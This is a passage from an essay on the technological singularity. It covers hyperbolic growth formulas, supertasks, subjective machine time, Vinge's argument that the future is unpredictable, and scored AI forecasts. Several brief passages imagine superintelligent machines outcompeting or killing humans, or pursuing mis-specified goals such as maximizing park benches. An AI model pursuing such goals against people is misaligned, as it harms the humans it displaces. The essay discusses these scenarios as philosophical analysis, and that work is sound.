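For its first three decades the formula was, if anything, too low. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the original paper and its singular date, while IBTimes UK reports that it fell behind from about 1993. Actual and predicted population were so close at the time that the disagreement hardly matters. By 2020 the formula was more than three times too high, and for the day before the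 singular date it predicts roughly one person for every two square metres of land.

Even if the singular date were in 2032, at the far end of the margin of error, there should be more than 30 billion people by now.

For any date after the singular one, the bracket is negative. At the start of 2030, for example, it is −3.13. A negative number has no real 0.99th power, so the formula gives no population for these dates. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) uses a simplified version with an exponent of 1, a numerator of 215 billion and a singular date of 2026. That version gives a population of about −54 billion for 2030.

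Dates continue after November 13, 2026, even though the model gives no population for them. Pulse Nigeria's *Scientists predicted the world would end today, November 13, 2026* (2026) put the population that day at about 8.3 billion. According to IBTimes UK, the annual growth rate had peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, three years after the paper appeared. Women gained more education and paid work, contraception became easier to get, and families got smaller. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. Demographers can make that forecast because they use a different model, which has values for the 2080s.

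The formula also fails for the distant past. Bellina and colleagues point out that it puts the first human being nearly 200 billion years ago. At the time of the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, it gives about 16 people. So the formula has values for dates when there were no people, and perhaps for dates that never existed, but none for a year like 2030, when there will very likely be more than eight billion people. Whether a model has a value for a date is therefore a poor guide to whether that date exists, but step 3 of the argument relies on it.

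### What a missing value can tell us

*Financial bubbles* (2014) applies the series of shrinking doubling times to a population that first doubles in 34.65 years, and concludes that the process cannot continue beyond 69.3 years. This is correct about the process, because a population that has passed every finite level cannot double again, but it doesn't mean that time stops at 69.3 years. The paper also reports that economists automatically discard models with a finite-time singularity, whereas physicists often associate such a singularity with an important event.

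A model usually stops applying before the singular date it gives. Ord makes this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where he suggests reading the date as a deadline before which something outside the model must take over. For population, births had begun to slow more than sixty years before the deadline. Roger Koppl and colleagues, whom Bellina and colleagues quote, are therefore nearly right to treat such a date as "the point at which our model no longer applies".

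Bellina and colleagues advise against reading the date as a warning that a slowdown is near, because their models contain nothing that could cause one, such as a shortage of food. The date comes only from a curve fitted to past growth, so it gives no information about the obstacles ahead. Others had estimated a singular date of 2005 for output per person, close to the financial crisis of 2008, but Bellina and colleagues consider the match a coincidence. Their caution seems right, because a singular date shows that growth must leave the curve if the quantity cannot be infinite, but not how or when.

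Small changes to a model can supply the missing values. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a limiting term to von Foerster's equation, which removes the singular date while still fitting the historical data reasonably well. Another option is to make the population grow in yearly steps. If it starts at the simplified curve's figure of 21.5 billion for 2016 and gains N²/(215 billion) people each year, it reaches 132 billion in 2026 and 8.6 trillion in 2030. These numbers are absurd, which shows that a model can give a value for every date and still be badly wrong.

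Bellina and colleagues conclude that the infinity comes from treating a discrete world as continuous. But Ord's theorem shows that growth in steps can still reach infinity by a finite date if the time between steps shrinks quickly enough.

When a model's equations break down at some future time, a real event may or may not happen then. *Against The Singularity*, an essay by a critic of the idea, says "If your model breaks, then that's a problem with your model", and it is right that the breakdown need not correspond to an event. A dripping tap is a case where it does. As a drop comes away, the neck that holds it gets thinner, and in the usual equations of fluid flow the neck's width reaches zero in a finite time while the pressure there becomes infinite. The equations break down at the moment the drop separates. Afterwards there are two bodies of water, and the same equations describe both.

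### Carrying a solution past its singular moment

Simply putting a later date into the formula is an unreliable way to get past a singular date. Moravec's example from 2003, with the exponent (n + 1)/n, shows two ways in which it can go wrong. Its solution is

x = 1/(1 − t/n)^n

If n = 1, the singular date is t = 1, and the formula gives −1 at t = 2. The curve after the singular date still satisfies the growth equation, but a computer cannot have a negative speed. If n = 2, the singular date is t = 2, and the formula gives 4 at t = 3 and 1 at t = 4. These speeds are possible, but they are falling, and the growth equation requires x to rise whenever it is positive. The curve after the singular date is therefore not a solution of the equation that produced the curve before it. Bellina and colleagues' curve for world output has the same inverse-square form, and it also falls from infinity after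 its singular date, which its own growth equation does not allow.

Physicists have a better method for a collision between two point masses under Newton's law of gravity. If the Earth and Sun were points and the Earth stopped in its orbit, it would fall straight towards the Sun and collide with it after about 65 days. As t approaches the collision time t*, the distance between them shrinks in proportion to (t* − t)^(2/3) and their speed grows without limit. At zero distance, Newton's law requires dividing by zero, so the acceleration is undefined and the solution stops.

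Early in the twentieth century the mathematicians Karl Sundman and Tullio Levi-Civita found ways to continue it. For a head-on fall, one replaces the distance r with a new variable u, where r = u², and replaces time with a parameter s that advances by dt/r. The equation of motion then becomes

d²u/ds² = (E/2)u

where E is the energy per unit of mass, which is negative for an object that starts at rest. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, and nothing goes wrong in it at u = 0. The variable u passes smoothly from positive to negative. Because r is the square of u, the distance falls to zero and then grows again, so the Earth bounces back and returns to its starting point after about 129 days.

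Near misses give a reason, beyond the change of variables, to choose the bounce over other continuations, such as the Earth passing straight through the Sun. If the Earth had a slight sideways motion, it would follow a long, thin ellipse, swing closely around the Sun and return almost the way it came. The smaller the sideways motion, the closer this path gets to the bounce.

Switching from speed to time per operation likewise removes the infinity from hyperbolic growth, but for r = 2 the time becomes negative after the singular date, so the machine would finish each operation before starting it. In the collision, squaring u removes the minus sign, but computing speed has no comparable rule. To continue the growth curve, we would need to know what else the machine does near t*, which the equation does not specify.

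Even in Newtonian mechanics, the method does not always work. When three bodies nearly collide at the same moment, a tiny change in their approach can send them off in quite different directions. Near misses therefore generally give no natural choice of what happens after an actual three-body collision.

### A lamp with no last switch

In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson described a lamp that is initially off. Someone switches it on after one minute, off after another half minute, on after another quarter, and so on. By the end of two minutes the switch has moved infinitely many times. Thomson asked whether the lamp is then on or off. It seems it cannot be on, since every time someone turned it on they later turned it off, and by the same reasoning it seems it cannot be off. Thomson concluded that such a sequence, called a supertask, is impossible.

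In 1962 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf found the gap in this reasoning. The instructions cover every moment before two minutes, but none from then on. Each time the lamp is switched on, it is later switched off, but always before the two minutes are up. The lamp could therefore be either on or off at two minutes without contradicting the instructions.

At the end, the lamp is either on or off, and the description simply doesn't determine which. O'Connell's way of putting this, that the lamp is in a third, underdetermined state, is misleading. Averaging the states doesn't help either. If "off" is 0 and "on" is 1, the running average approaches ½, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Thomson had already asked what state of a lamp ½ could stand for.

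The philosophers John Earman and John Norton showed how further details can settle whether Thomson's lamp ends up on or off. In their example, a metal ball bounces on a metal plate, staying in the air for one minute, then half a minute, then a quarter, and so on, until it comes to rest after two minutes. The lamp ends up on if the ball completes a circuit when it touches the plate, and off if contact breaks the circuit. Both set-ups fit Thomson's pattern of infinitely many switches.

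A puzzle by the mathematician John Littlewood is closer to infinite growth, because it involves a number that passes every finite level. Balls numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on lie beside a very large jar. In the first step, someone puts in balls 1 to 10 and takes out ball 1. In the second, they put in balls 11 to 20 and take out ball 2, and so on. Each step takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many steps finish in a finite time. After n steps the jar holds 9n balls, so the number in the jar grows without limit as that time approaches. Yet at that time the jar is empty, because each ball was taken out in the step with its own number.

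The answer assumes that balls do not jump from place to place, so a ball stays out once it has been removed. If each step instead removes the highest-numbered ball in the new batch (ball 10, then 20, then 30), the jar still holds 9n balls after n steps, so the growth curve is the same. But balls 1 to 9 never leave, nor do 11 to 19, and infinitely many remain at the end. The growth curve therefore does not determine what is in the jar afterwards, which also depends on which balls were removed.

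Supertasks can leave the later state open even when the description includes the laws of motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of infinitely many particles in which each moves twice as fast as the one before it. Collisions drive every particle out of every position it could occupy, and after one second none of them is anywhere in space. Classical mechanics also allows the reverse, in which particles appear in empty space, so what was there earlier does not fix what is there later. Similarly, O'Connell explains that the spacetimes where Alice learns the result of Bob's infinite computation have no Cauchy surface, which is a slice through the universe at one time whose contents fix the whole past and future. Alice still gets the result after every one of Bob's steps, so her "after" makes sense even though no earlier state of the universe fixes everything that happens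 to her there.

If we set aside physical limits, the original series of speed doublings has the same gaps. Speed passes every finite level within four years, and there is no last generation of machines. Suppose the work alternates between two data centres, moving with each new machine. The series doesn't determine which centre, if either, is doing the work at four years. Now suppose engineers switch off each machine when its successor starts. At four years every machine in the series is off, so speed is zero unless someone starts a machine from outside the series. If the engineers instead leave every machine on, infinitely many are running at four years. The fastest machine's speed follows the same curve in both cases until then.

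## Time for the fast machines and time for everyone else

In the series of speed doublings, the singular date comes after four years by an outside clock. Subjective time measures how much the machines have thought or computed, and each doubling takes them two subjective years of work, however short it is by the outside clock. Since infinitely many doublings fit in before year 4, the machines live through infinitely many subjective years before then.

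| Outside clock | Machines' speed | Subjective years lived | How long one outside second lasts for the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 second |
| Year 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 seconds |
| Year 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 seconds |
| 34 hours before year 4 | 1,024 | 20 | 17 minutes |
| 2 minutes before year 4 | 1 million | 40 | 12 days |
| 0.1 seconds before year 4 | 1 billion | 60 | 34 years |

On the machines' own clock, their speed doubles every two years, which is exponential growth with no singular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the same is true of any growth counted in trips around the self-improvement loop instead of years. A singular date appears only when we date those trips by an outside clock.

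This is the best case for saying that "after the singularity" depends on who is speaking. Year 5 will be after the singularity for people, but the machines will always have infinitely many subjective years left before year 4, and no moment of their lives will come after it.

The argument works only for growth of a certain strength. Suppose the machines also become better designers, so that each doubling takes half as many subjective years as the one before. The doublings take 2, 1, ½ and so on, for a total of four subjective years, or two years and eight months by the outside clock. Speed still becomes infinite, but these machines have lived only four subjective years by the singular date and can ask what comes next, just as people can. The argument also requires the extra computing to go into speed. If it goes into running more minds at the original speed, none of them has lived longer than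 four years by year 4.

### Insiders and outsiders

Hutter described how an explosion would look to insiders and to outsiders. The insiders are minds, perhaps copied from human brains, in a simulated world run on computers whose power grows hyperbolically. The outsiders are ordinary people.

The outsiders never witness intelligence becoming infinite. They see the simulated society speed up and perhaps become more intelligent, but it soon moves too fast for them to follow or to talk with anyone inside. Hutter suggested that the society might then look more and more like noise, and compared it to a library that contains every possible book and therefore no information. If the society keeps turning more matter into computers, the outsiders must also compete with it for resources or flee, and eventually it expands too fast for them to escape.

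The insiders may not notice the speedup. If the computers run both the minds and their simulated surroundings faster by the same factor, a simulated cup of coffee still takes the same number of thoughts to go cold. The insiders would notice the change only if they could see the real world, where people would seem to get slower, though no less intelligent, and everything would slow towards a complete halt.

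Hutter pointed out that this is the reverse of a fall into a black hole. A falling astronaut crosses the event horizon and reaches the centre in a finite time by their own watch, but a distant observer sees the astronaut slow down and never cross. Insiders in the simulated world are like the distant observer, because they have infinite time and see everyone else slow down.

That comparison counts against the idea that "after" depends on the speaker. The astronaut crosses the horizon, although nobody outside ever sees it happen. In the same way, year 4 arrives on Earth, although the machines never see it.

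A short post called *The event horizon is near* suggests that Kurzweil's singularity is more like an event horizon, because it would always seem further down to someone falling in. That may be how change would feel to people who speed up along with their machines. But an astronaut falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon at a definite time, whether or not they notice.

In *Hutter on Singularity*, Hanson doubts that outsiders would lose touch so completely. Change was faster inside farming societies than among the foragers around them, and faster again inside industrial cities. Outsiders found the faster change harder to understand, but there was no sharp boundary where understanding became impossible. He also expects older ways of life to continue through many doublings of a new economy, as farming did alongside industry. But his examples are much milder than an unlimited speed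 explosion. He estimates that growth sped up less than 300-fold with each transition, and the machines' speed passes that factor at the ninth doubling.

### A millionfold speed-up

After 20 doublings, the machines think about a million times as fast as they did at the start. They experience a year in about half a minute of ordinary time. For them, a person's three-second remark lasts five weeks, and an hour-long meeting lasts more than a century.

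For a machine running a million times faster than a human, light travels 300 metres per subjective second, slightly slower than sound normally travels in air. Two such machines in the same building could still talk normally, but a reply that takes a fifth of a second to arrive from another continent over the internet would feel like a wait of more than two days. Only a millionth as much light would arrive in each subjective second, so a street in full sunlight would look dimmer than one under a full moon.

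Hutter suggested that people could record the simulated world and replay it in slow motion. They would understand it only if human intelligence were not too far below the maximum. At this speed, a one-minute recording would take almost two years to watch.

These delays make it hard to hide a speed-up from the insiders. The speed of light is fixed, so a machine that timed signals across the building would find them taking longer and longer as it sped up. Machines that improve their own hardware must also build and test it in the outside world, where they would notice the wait. In his reply to Hutter, Chalmers similarly thought that the insiders would probably have unaccelerated processes to compare themselves with, and that better algorithms would change how they think as well as how fast.

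If the outside processes have a minimum duration, progress can look explosive to people while the machines experience something closer to stagnation. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a day, which is roughly how long fruit flies need to double in number at their fastest. The 21st doubling then takes one day by the outside clock, but about 2,900 subjective years for the machines. That is about three times as long as the farming economy took to double, which Hanson estimates at 900 years. Hutter expected the insiders to experience progress at a normal subjective pace, but that requires everything progress depends on to speed up with them.

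### Dates the machines never reach

Even if the machines never experience year 4, they can talk about year 5. In year 3 they could launch a probe that will reach Saturn in year 8, calculate where it will arrive, and tell people. People refer to dates beyond their own deaths in the same way. Astronomers know that Venus will next pass in front of the Sun in December 2117, although very few people alive now will see it.

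Whether a date falls within the speaker's own life depends on who is speaking. Many people can truthfully say "I will be alive in year 5", even if no machine will still be running then, as may be the case. People and machines can still agree that year 5 comes after year 4.

Philosophers have discussed a very similar case. David Lewis distinguished external time, or time itself, from a traveller's personal time, which is roughly what the traveller's wristwatch measures. Gilmore's *The Metaphysics of Mortals* describes a man who lives normally until his last hour. He then fits a year of personal time into the first 30 minutes, another year into the next 15, and so on without end. Roy Sorensen held that such a person dies when the hour is over.

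Gilmore thinks that John never dies. He holds that someone who dies at a given instant must have a last, finite stretch of personal time before it, but John always has infinitely many years ahead of him. Gilmore compares him to Berta, a time traveller who lives forever but whose trips into the past get shorter and shorter, so that she stays ever closer to one date. It seems clear that Berta does not die on that date, and Gilmore finds no relevant difference between her and John.

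Neither view makes the time after John's hour meaningless. Gilmore describes another character, Luis, who lives through all of an infinitely long era that is followed by a second one. Gilmore considers Luis immortal, yet explicitly accepts that there are times after Luis's life.

The machines' infinitely many subjective years before year 4 also do not rule out more years after it. Gilmore describes a woman called Luisa who survives into the second era, so she has years of life that come after infinitely many others. A machine that survived into year 5 would be in the same position, but the series of doublings does not determine whether any machine survives.

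An atomic clock fixed to the machine would agree with the clock on the office wall, and both would reach year 4, because running a program faster is not a relativistic effect. The fact that relativity has no single true clock is therefore not an objection here. Richmond (2017), in *On behalf of spore gods*, relies on that fact to defend another of Sorensen's ideas, a being whose finite personal time is spread over an infinite past and future. He argues that personal time is as genuine as external time.

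Relativity also preserves the order of cause and effect for every observer. Richmond's main example uses the same kind of spacetime as Bob's infinite computation. In it, one traveller's finite journey begins before another observer's infinite history and ends after it, and all observers agree on that order.

Subjective time may not be what matters in a life. Sorensen thought that John should regard his last hour as almost as good as ordinary immortality. But counting thoughts or computing steps does not show how long an experience feels, or how much its felt length matters. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen argues that no known account of subjective duration makes it a plausible measure of how much an experience benefits or harms a person. Infinitely many subjective years might therefore be worth less than they sound.

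### When the speeding up stops

The subjective future is infinite only if the doublings never end. The one-kilogram machine would reach Lloyd's physical limit after about 119 doublings. At two subjective years each, the explosion would last about 238 subjective years.

After that, the machines run at a constant speed. Year 4 is four subjective years away, so they reach it at the age of 242. Year 5 comes after a finite wait of about 7 × 10^35 more subjective years. The outside world looks almost motionless to them, but it no longer appears to be slowing down.

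A lower ceiling on machine speed would reduce the difference between machine time and human time. If the doublings stopped after the 59th because of the time light needs to cross the machine, the machines would be 122 subjective years old at year 4 and would reach year 5 about 6 × 10^17 subjective years later. With any such ceiling, there would be time after the singular date for machines that kept running, just as there would be for people.

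### An explosion that nobody observes

Hutter asked in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if the insiders feel nothing unusual and the outsiders cannot recognise it. He compared this to the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. He thought the way to make progress was to clarify what intelligence is.

A speed explosion, at least, would have happened whether or not anyone noticed it. People could measure it without understanding any of the machines' thoughts, for example by counting how many operations the computers complete per second.

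An explosion in intelligence is harder to detect, but both sides could look for one. The insiders could keep a copy of an early generation and give both it and the newest one the same problems and the same number of computing steps. If the newest generation did far better, it would have gained something besides speed. People outside could run the same comparison with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring a very large number, so they wouldn't have to follow the machines' reasoning. A test like this would cover only some kinds of intelligence.

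Chalmers likewise thought that we could distinguish better algorithms from faster ones reasonably well and then stipulate which improvements count as intelligence. He was more inclined than Hutter to think that both sides would notice an explosion. Even an explosion that used a fixed amount of matter would probably affect the world outside, and an expanding one might bring brief contact with people, or their sudden death. He agreed that outsiders would probably not observe the whole process. That alone would not put the explosion in doubt, since geologists know that the Alps rose although nobody watched.

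## Whether anything can be known about what follows

In the unpredictability sense, there is a time after the singularity, with ordinary calendar dates, but nobody living before it can say anything useful about it. Vinge met this problem as a young writer, when he wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on predicting minds smarter than one's own, quotes the editor John Campbell's rejection letter to him: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

 

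The argument behind the letter, which Vinge later made his own, has four steps.

1. After some date, minds greater than ours will drive progress.
2. To predict what a mind will do, one must be at least as intelligent as that mind.
3. Nobody before that date is as intelligent as those minds.
4. So nobody before that date can predict what happens after it.

In 1993 Vinge wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". Five years later, for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) then debated it for two weeks on the Extropians' email list. Vinge noticed that these commentators mostly disputed the claim that we can't see past the singularity, whereas people usually doubted that machines could match humans at all.

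### Whether greater minds would drive everything

The first premise has to mean better minds, not just faster ones. Vinge called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity". Given enough time, people could follow whatever such a mind thought, so only what he called "strong superhumanity" could put what follows beyond human understanding.

The premise also has to apply to everything people want to predict. The physicist Michael Nielsen objected that superintelligent machines might not want to dominate every part of life, or be able to. He pointed out that people and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly occupy different niches. If machines and people lived side by side in this way, parts of human life would stay as predictable as before. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that superhumans might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where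 data could move faster, though second-rate ones might still have to stay on Earth with us.

Coexistence would not guarantee predictability, however. People do not compete with bacteria for much, and they still invented antibiotics.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The second premise has a short proof for chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that if you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So a weaker player cannot reliably predict its moves without a computer's help. The proof is sound, but it applies only to predicting exact moves.

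Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, considers a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their styles apart, so for either player he can only guess the best move he can find himself. His belief that Kasparov is better still has content, because it lets him predict that Kasparov will win. In the same way, a passenger in a strange city can be confident that the friend driving will reach the airport, even if the passenger doesn't know any of the turns.

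Your prediction of who will win a chess game need not come from your predictions of the moves, as an imaginary player called RandomBlue shows. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a probability of 5 percent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with the probabilities you gave. You make the same predictions about both players' moves on every turn, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably strong for a reason you missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

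This is also true of simple systems. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of a thermostat set to 20 degrees. Anyone can predict the room's temperature without being able to predict when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. A system that steers towards a goal can make the world more predictable with respect to that goal.

Such predictions require knowing the goal and trusting the system to reach it. In chess, the rules supply the goal and also limit the means. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock over the board. A superintelligence acting in the wider world would have no such rules limiting its means. People might correctly predict that it would reach its goal and still not know what would happen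 to them in the process.

### Goals and limits

Bostrom argued in his 1998 comment that people could predict a superintelligence's goals too, because they would choose them. It would have the values its makers gave it and no reason to change the most basic ones. He therefore expected a fairly small number of possible futures. In each, the machines would arrange matter to maximize whatever their makers valued. He conceded that it might still be hard to work out what such a world would look like, or to imagine living in it.

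This forecast is reliable only to the extent that the makers can control the result. Bostrom himself mentioned a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many park benches as possible. He thought that somebody would have to make a serious mistake to build one, but such mistakes are hard to rule out when nobody has built a superintelligence before.

Some of a superintelligence's means may be predictable even if its goal is unknown. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine. They could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Bostrom similarly expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, because matter and energy are useful for most purposes. This is a conjecture about what most goals would require,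 and a machine whose goals concerned only one planet might stay there.

Physical law gives firmer predictions. The limits on energy, heat and signal speed apply to any machine, however intelligent, and people can discover further limits on machines they can't yet build. Nielsen's example was the 1982 proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, which used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Vinge had once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure would be attainable after the singularity, but he accepted that Nielsen had given good examples of goals that would not be.

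Superhuman minds would also have limited foresight. AI Impacts calculates that the uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks, so nobody can predict the ball's path beyond that point. Measuring a thousand times more finely, if that were possible, would add only about four bounces. People can therefore be confident today that a superintelligence will not predict a hundred bounces of an undisturbed ball.

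Limits like these mostly rule out possibilities. They leave open nearly everything people would like to know, including whether humans will still exist.

### Goldfish, insects and slow computers

Vinge also claimed that people could no more understand superhumans than goldfish can understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and already have several sciences of the mind. Groups of people also manage systems that no single member fully understands.

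Damien Sullivan had made a more general argument on the email list that July. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, so "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." Nielsen objected that the two imitations might need very different physical resources. A person working by hand at one operation per second would need more than 30 million years to follow one second's work by a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second. That person could understand every step but would finish long after the chip did. Sullivan's argument therefore supports the claim that understanding is possible in principle, but it gives little reason to think that prediction is.

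Hal Finney defended a more modest kind of foresight by comparing people facing superhuman intelligence to insects facing people. Insects do not understand people, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that also applies to people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and cockroaches and lice thrive in human company. People might likewise predict the features of superhuman behaviour that they can describe in their own terms.

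But Finney's insects are the survivors of natural selection, which fitted lice to people over many generations and weeded out insects whose instincts did not work. People would have no such history with the first superintelligence. Even evolved instincts can fail against new threats, since a butterfly's habit of avoiding large animals does not protect it from insecticide.

### What Vinge conceded

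In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this "a limited notion".

He had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind at the human level could understand higher levels at least in a general way. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more moderate picture increasingly plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with far more going on beneath it. Such a being would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition, whom we can imagine even if we could never have those intuitions ourselves.

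Hanson wrote on 7 September that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Nine days later he was less satisfied, writing that as far as he could tell, Vinge's concept amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

That is a little unkind, but the mild claim does not imply a date at which foresight ends, since progress can become harder to understand gradually. The mild claim is also much easier to believe, because it requires only that people could not predict the superhumans' exact moves and might be wrong about their goals. Both points survived the objections.

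### Whether the strong claim refutes itself

In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge predicts that soon after the creation of superhuman intelligence, "the human era will be ended". He also expects minds that can merge, copy parts of themselves, and communicate far faster than speech allows. These are claims about a period that is supposed to be unpredictable, and Vinge knew that this was awkward. He told the email list that he liked to speculate about the post-human world, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so.

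The argument that nobody today can know anything about what follows has a problem. Its first premise is that greater minds will drive progress after a certain date, and anyone who knows that already knows something about what follows. If the conclusion held without exception, nobody could know the premise, so nobody could use the argument to support the conclusion. The conclusion does not contradict itself, because it is a statement about people today, and an author's inconsistency does not refute it.

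A defender of the claim that nothing can be known about what comes after the singularity can make exceptions for the premise itself and for whatever can be deduced from it and the laws of physics. The claim is then consistent, but its strength depends on how much can be deduced. Bostrom thought a good deal could be, and nobody can settle the question just by asserting that the future is unknowable.

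Nielsen added that prediction does not require certainty. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. Predicting means judging some outcomes more likely than others. By that standard, anyone who accepts the strong claim cannot even consider superhuman machines more likely to obey the speed-of-light limit than to break it.

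Bostrom observed that if nobody can tell what present actions will lead to, nobody has a reason to try to make the singularity turn out well. Vinge thought preparation was worthwhile. In 1993 he compared the singularity to an avalanche whose starting conditions people could still influence, although they might not know the right nudge. In 1998 he wrote that if superhuman intelligence arrived gradually, thinking about what it might be like would be a matter of life and death.

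### A horizon that moves

Mike Lorrey wrote during the email discussion: "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future. It will NEVER be reached." He reasoned that people will amplify their own intelligence as they approach it, so they will see further ahead and still think of themselves as human. Today's internet culture would already be incomprehensible to some people, but those who live in it find it ordinary.

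Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity. He kept the word "singularity" because the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because talk of a horizon assumes that the person who reaches it is the same one who set out. He found it odd to say that an embryo that has grown into a child has moved on to a new horizon.

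Lorrey is right about one kind of horizon, the kind that moves forward as time passes. Suppose people can always foresee the main features of the next 20 years. In 2026 they can see as far as 2046, and in 2046 they will see as far as 2066, so they never reach their current horizon. But everyone who lives until 2046 will pass the 2026 horizon, whether or not their minds improve. That fixed horizon is the one that matters to people in 2026 who ask what they can know.

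Unlike with a receding horizon, forecasters' reach should shrink as the date of a wall approaches. If the wall stood at 2040, people could see 14 years ahead in 2026, four years ahead in 2036 and one year ahead in 2039.

How far ahead people can predict also depends on who is predicting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. They could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, the first time an AI had done so.

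Questions in forecasting contests usually resolve within months, but many decisions depend on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts think AI systems are still worse at these than the top superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about a 70 percent chance that machines will eventually predict much better than people, and a 30 percent chance that people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict.

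The second premise is that predicting a mind takes an equal mind. If machines do predict further ahead than people, then once they exist, people could ask them what follows, and the premise would no longer support the claim that people cannot know. They would still have to trust the answer, and people today cannot ask a machine that nobody has built.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked how well people have foreseen the approach to a singularity by scoring forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

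| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
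| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, who expected to wait about 29 years for a result that came in 21 months. Todd did little better, giving such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

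Some forecasts were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output yet. Forecasts for a single year also did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

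Nearly all of these errors were in the same direction, so forecasters could have corrected for them by expecting everything sooner. Progress therefore does not seem to have been impossible to predict. Todd suggests a similar correction for company leaders' forecasts, since whatever they said would happen within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Events also moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had considered extreme. However, good forecasters are easier to identify afterwards. When the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would make such progress in mathematics, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

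In the mathematics forecast, the researchers could describe the event well enough to answer a survey question about it, but they got the date wrong by almost three decades. Like the chess player who knows who will win, they had some idea of where things were going but very little idea of how soon.

Todd's scores cannot test Vinge's claim directly, because people still set the direction of AI research throughout those 18 months. A single round of scoring cannot show whether foresight is shrinking. To find out, someone would have to score forecasts with the same lead time year after year and check whether the errors kept growing even after forecasters had corrected for their known biases. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected two mistakes at the end of 2025. That is the opposite of what we would expect if foresight were shrinking, but he is only one forecaster,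 and he scored his own forecasts.

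## Whether the notion is coherent

Critics often call the singularity incoherent, but many of them mean that it is physically impossible, untestable or too vague to use. An idea is contradictory if it rules itself out, as "married bachelor" does. It is physically impossible if the laws of nature rule it out, as they do a perpetual-motion machine. It is untestable if no observation could count for or against it, and too vague to use if nobody can tell which cases it covers. These charges need different evidence, and some are incompatible. Physicists can reject perpetual-motion machines only because they understand what such a machine would do, so a claim that physics refutes cannot also be meaningless.

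### Chen's trilemma

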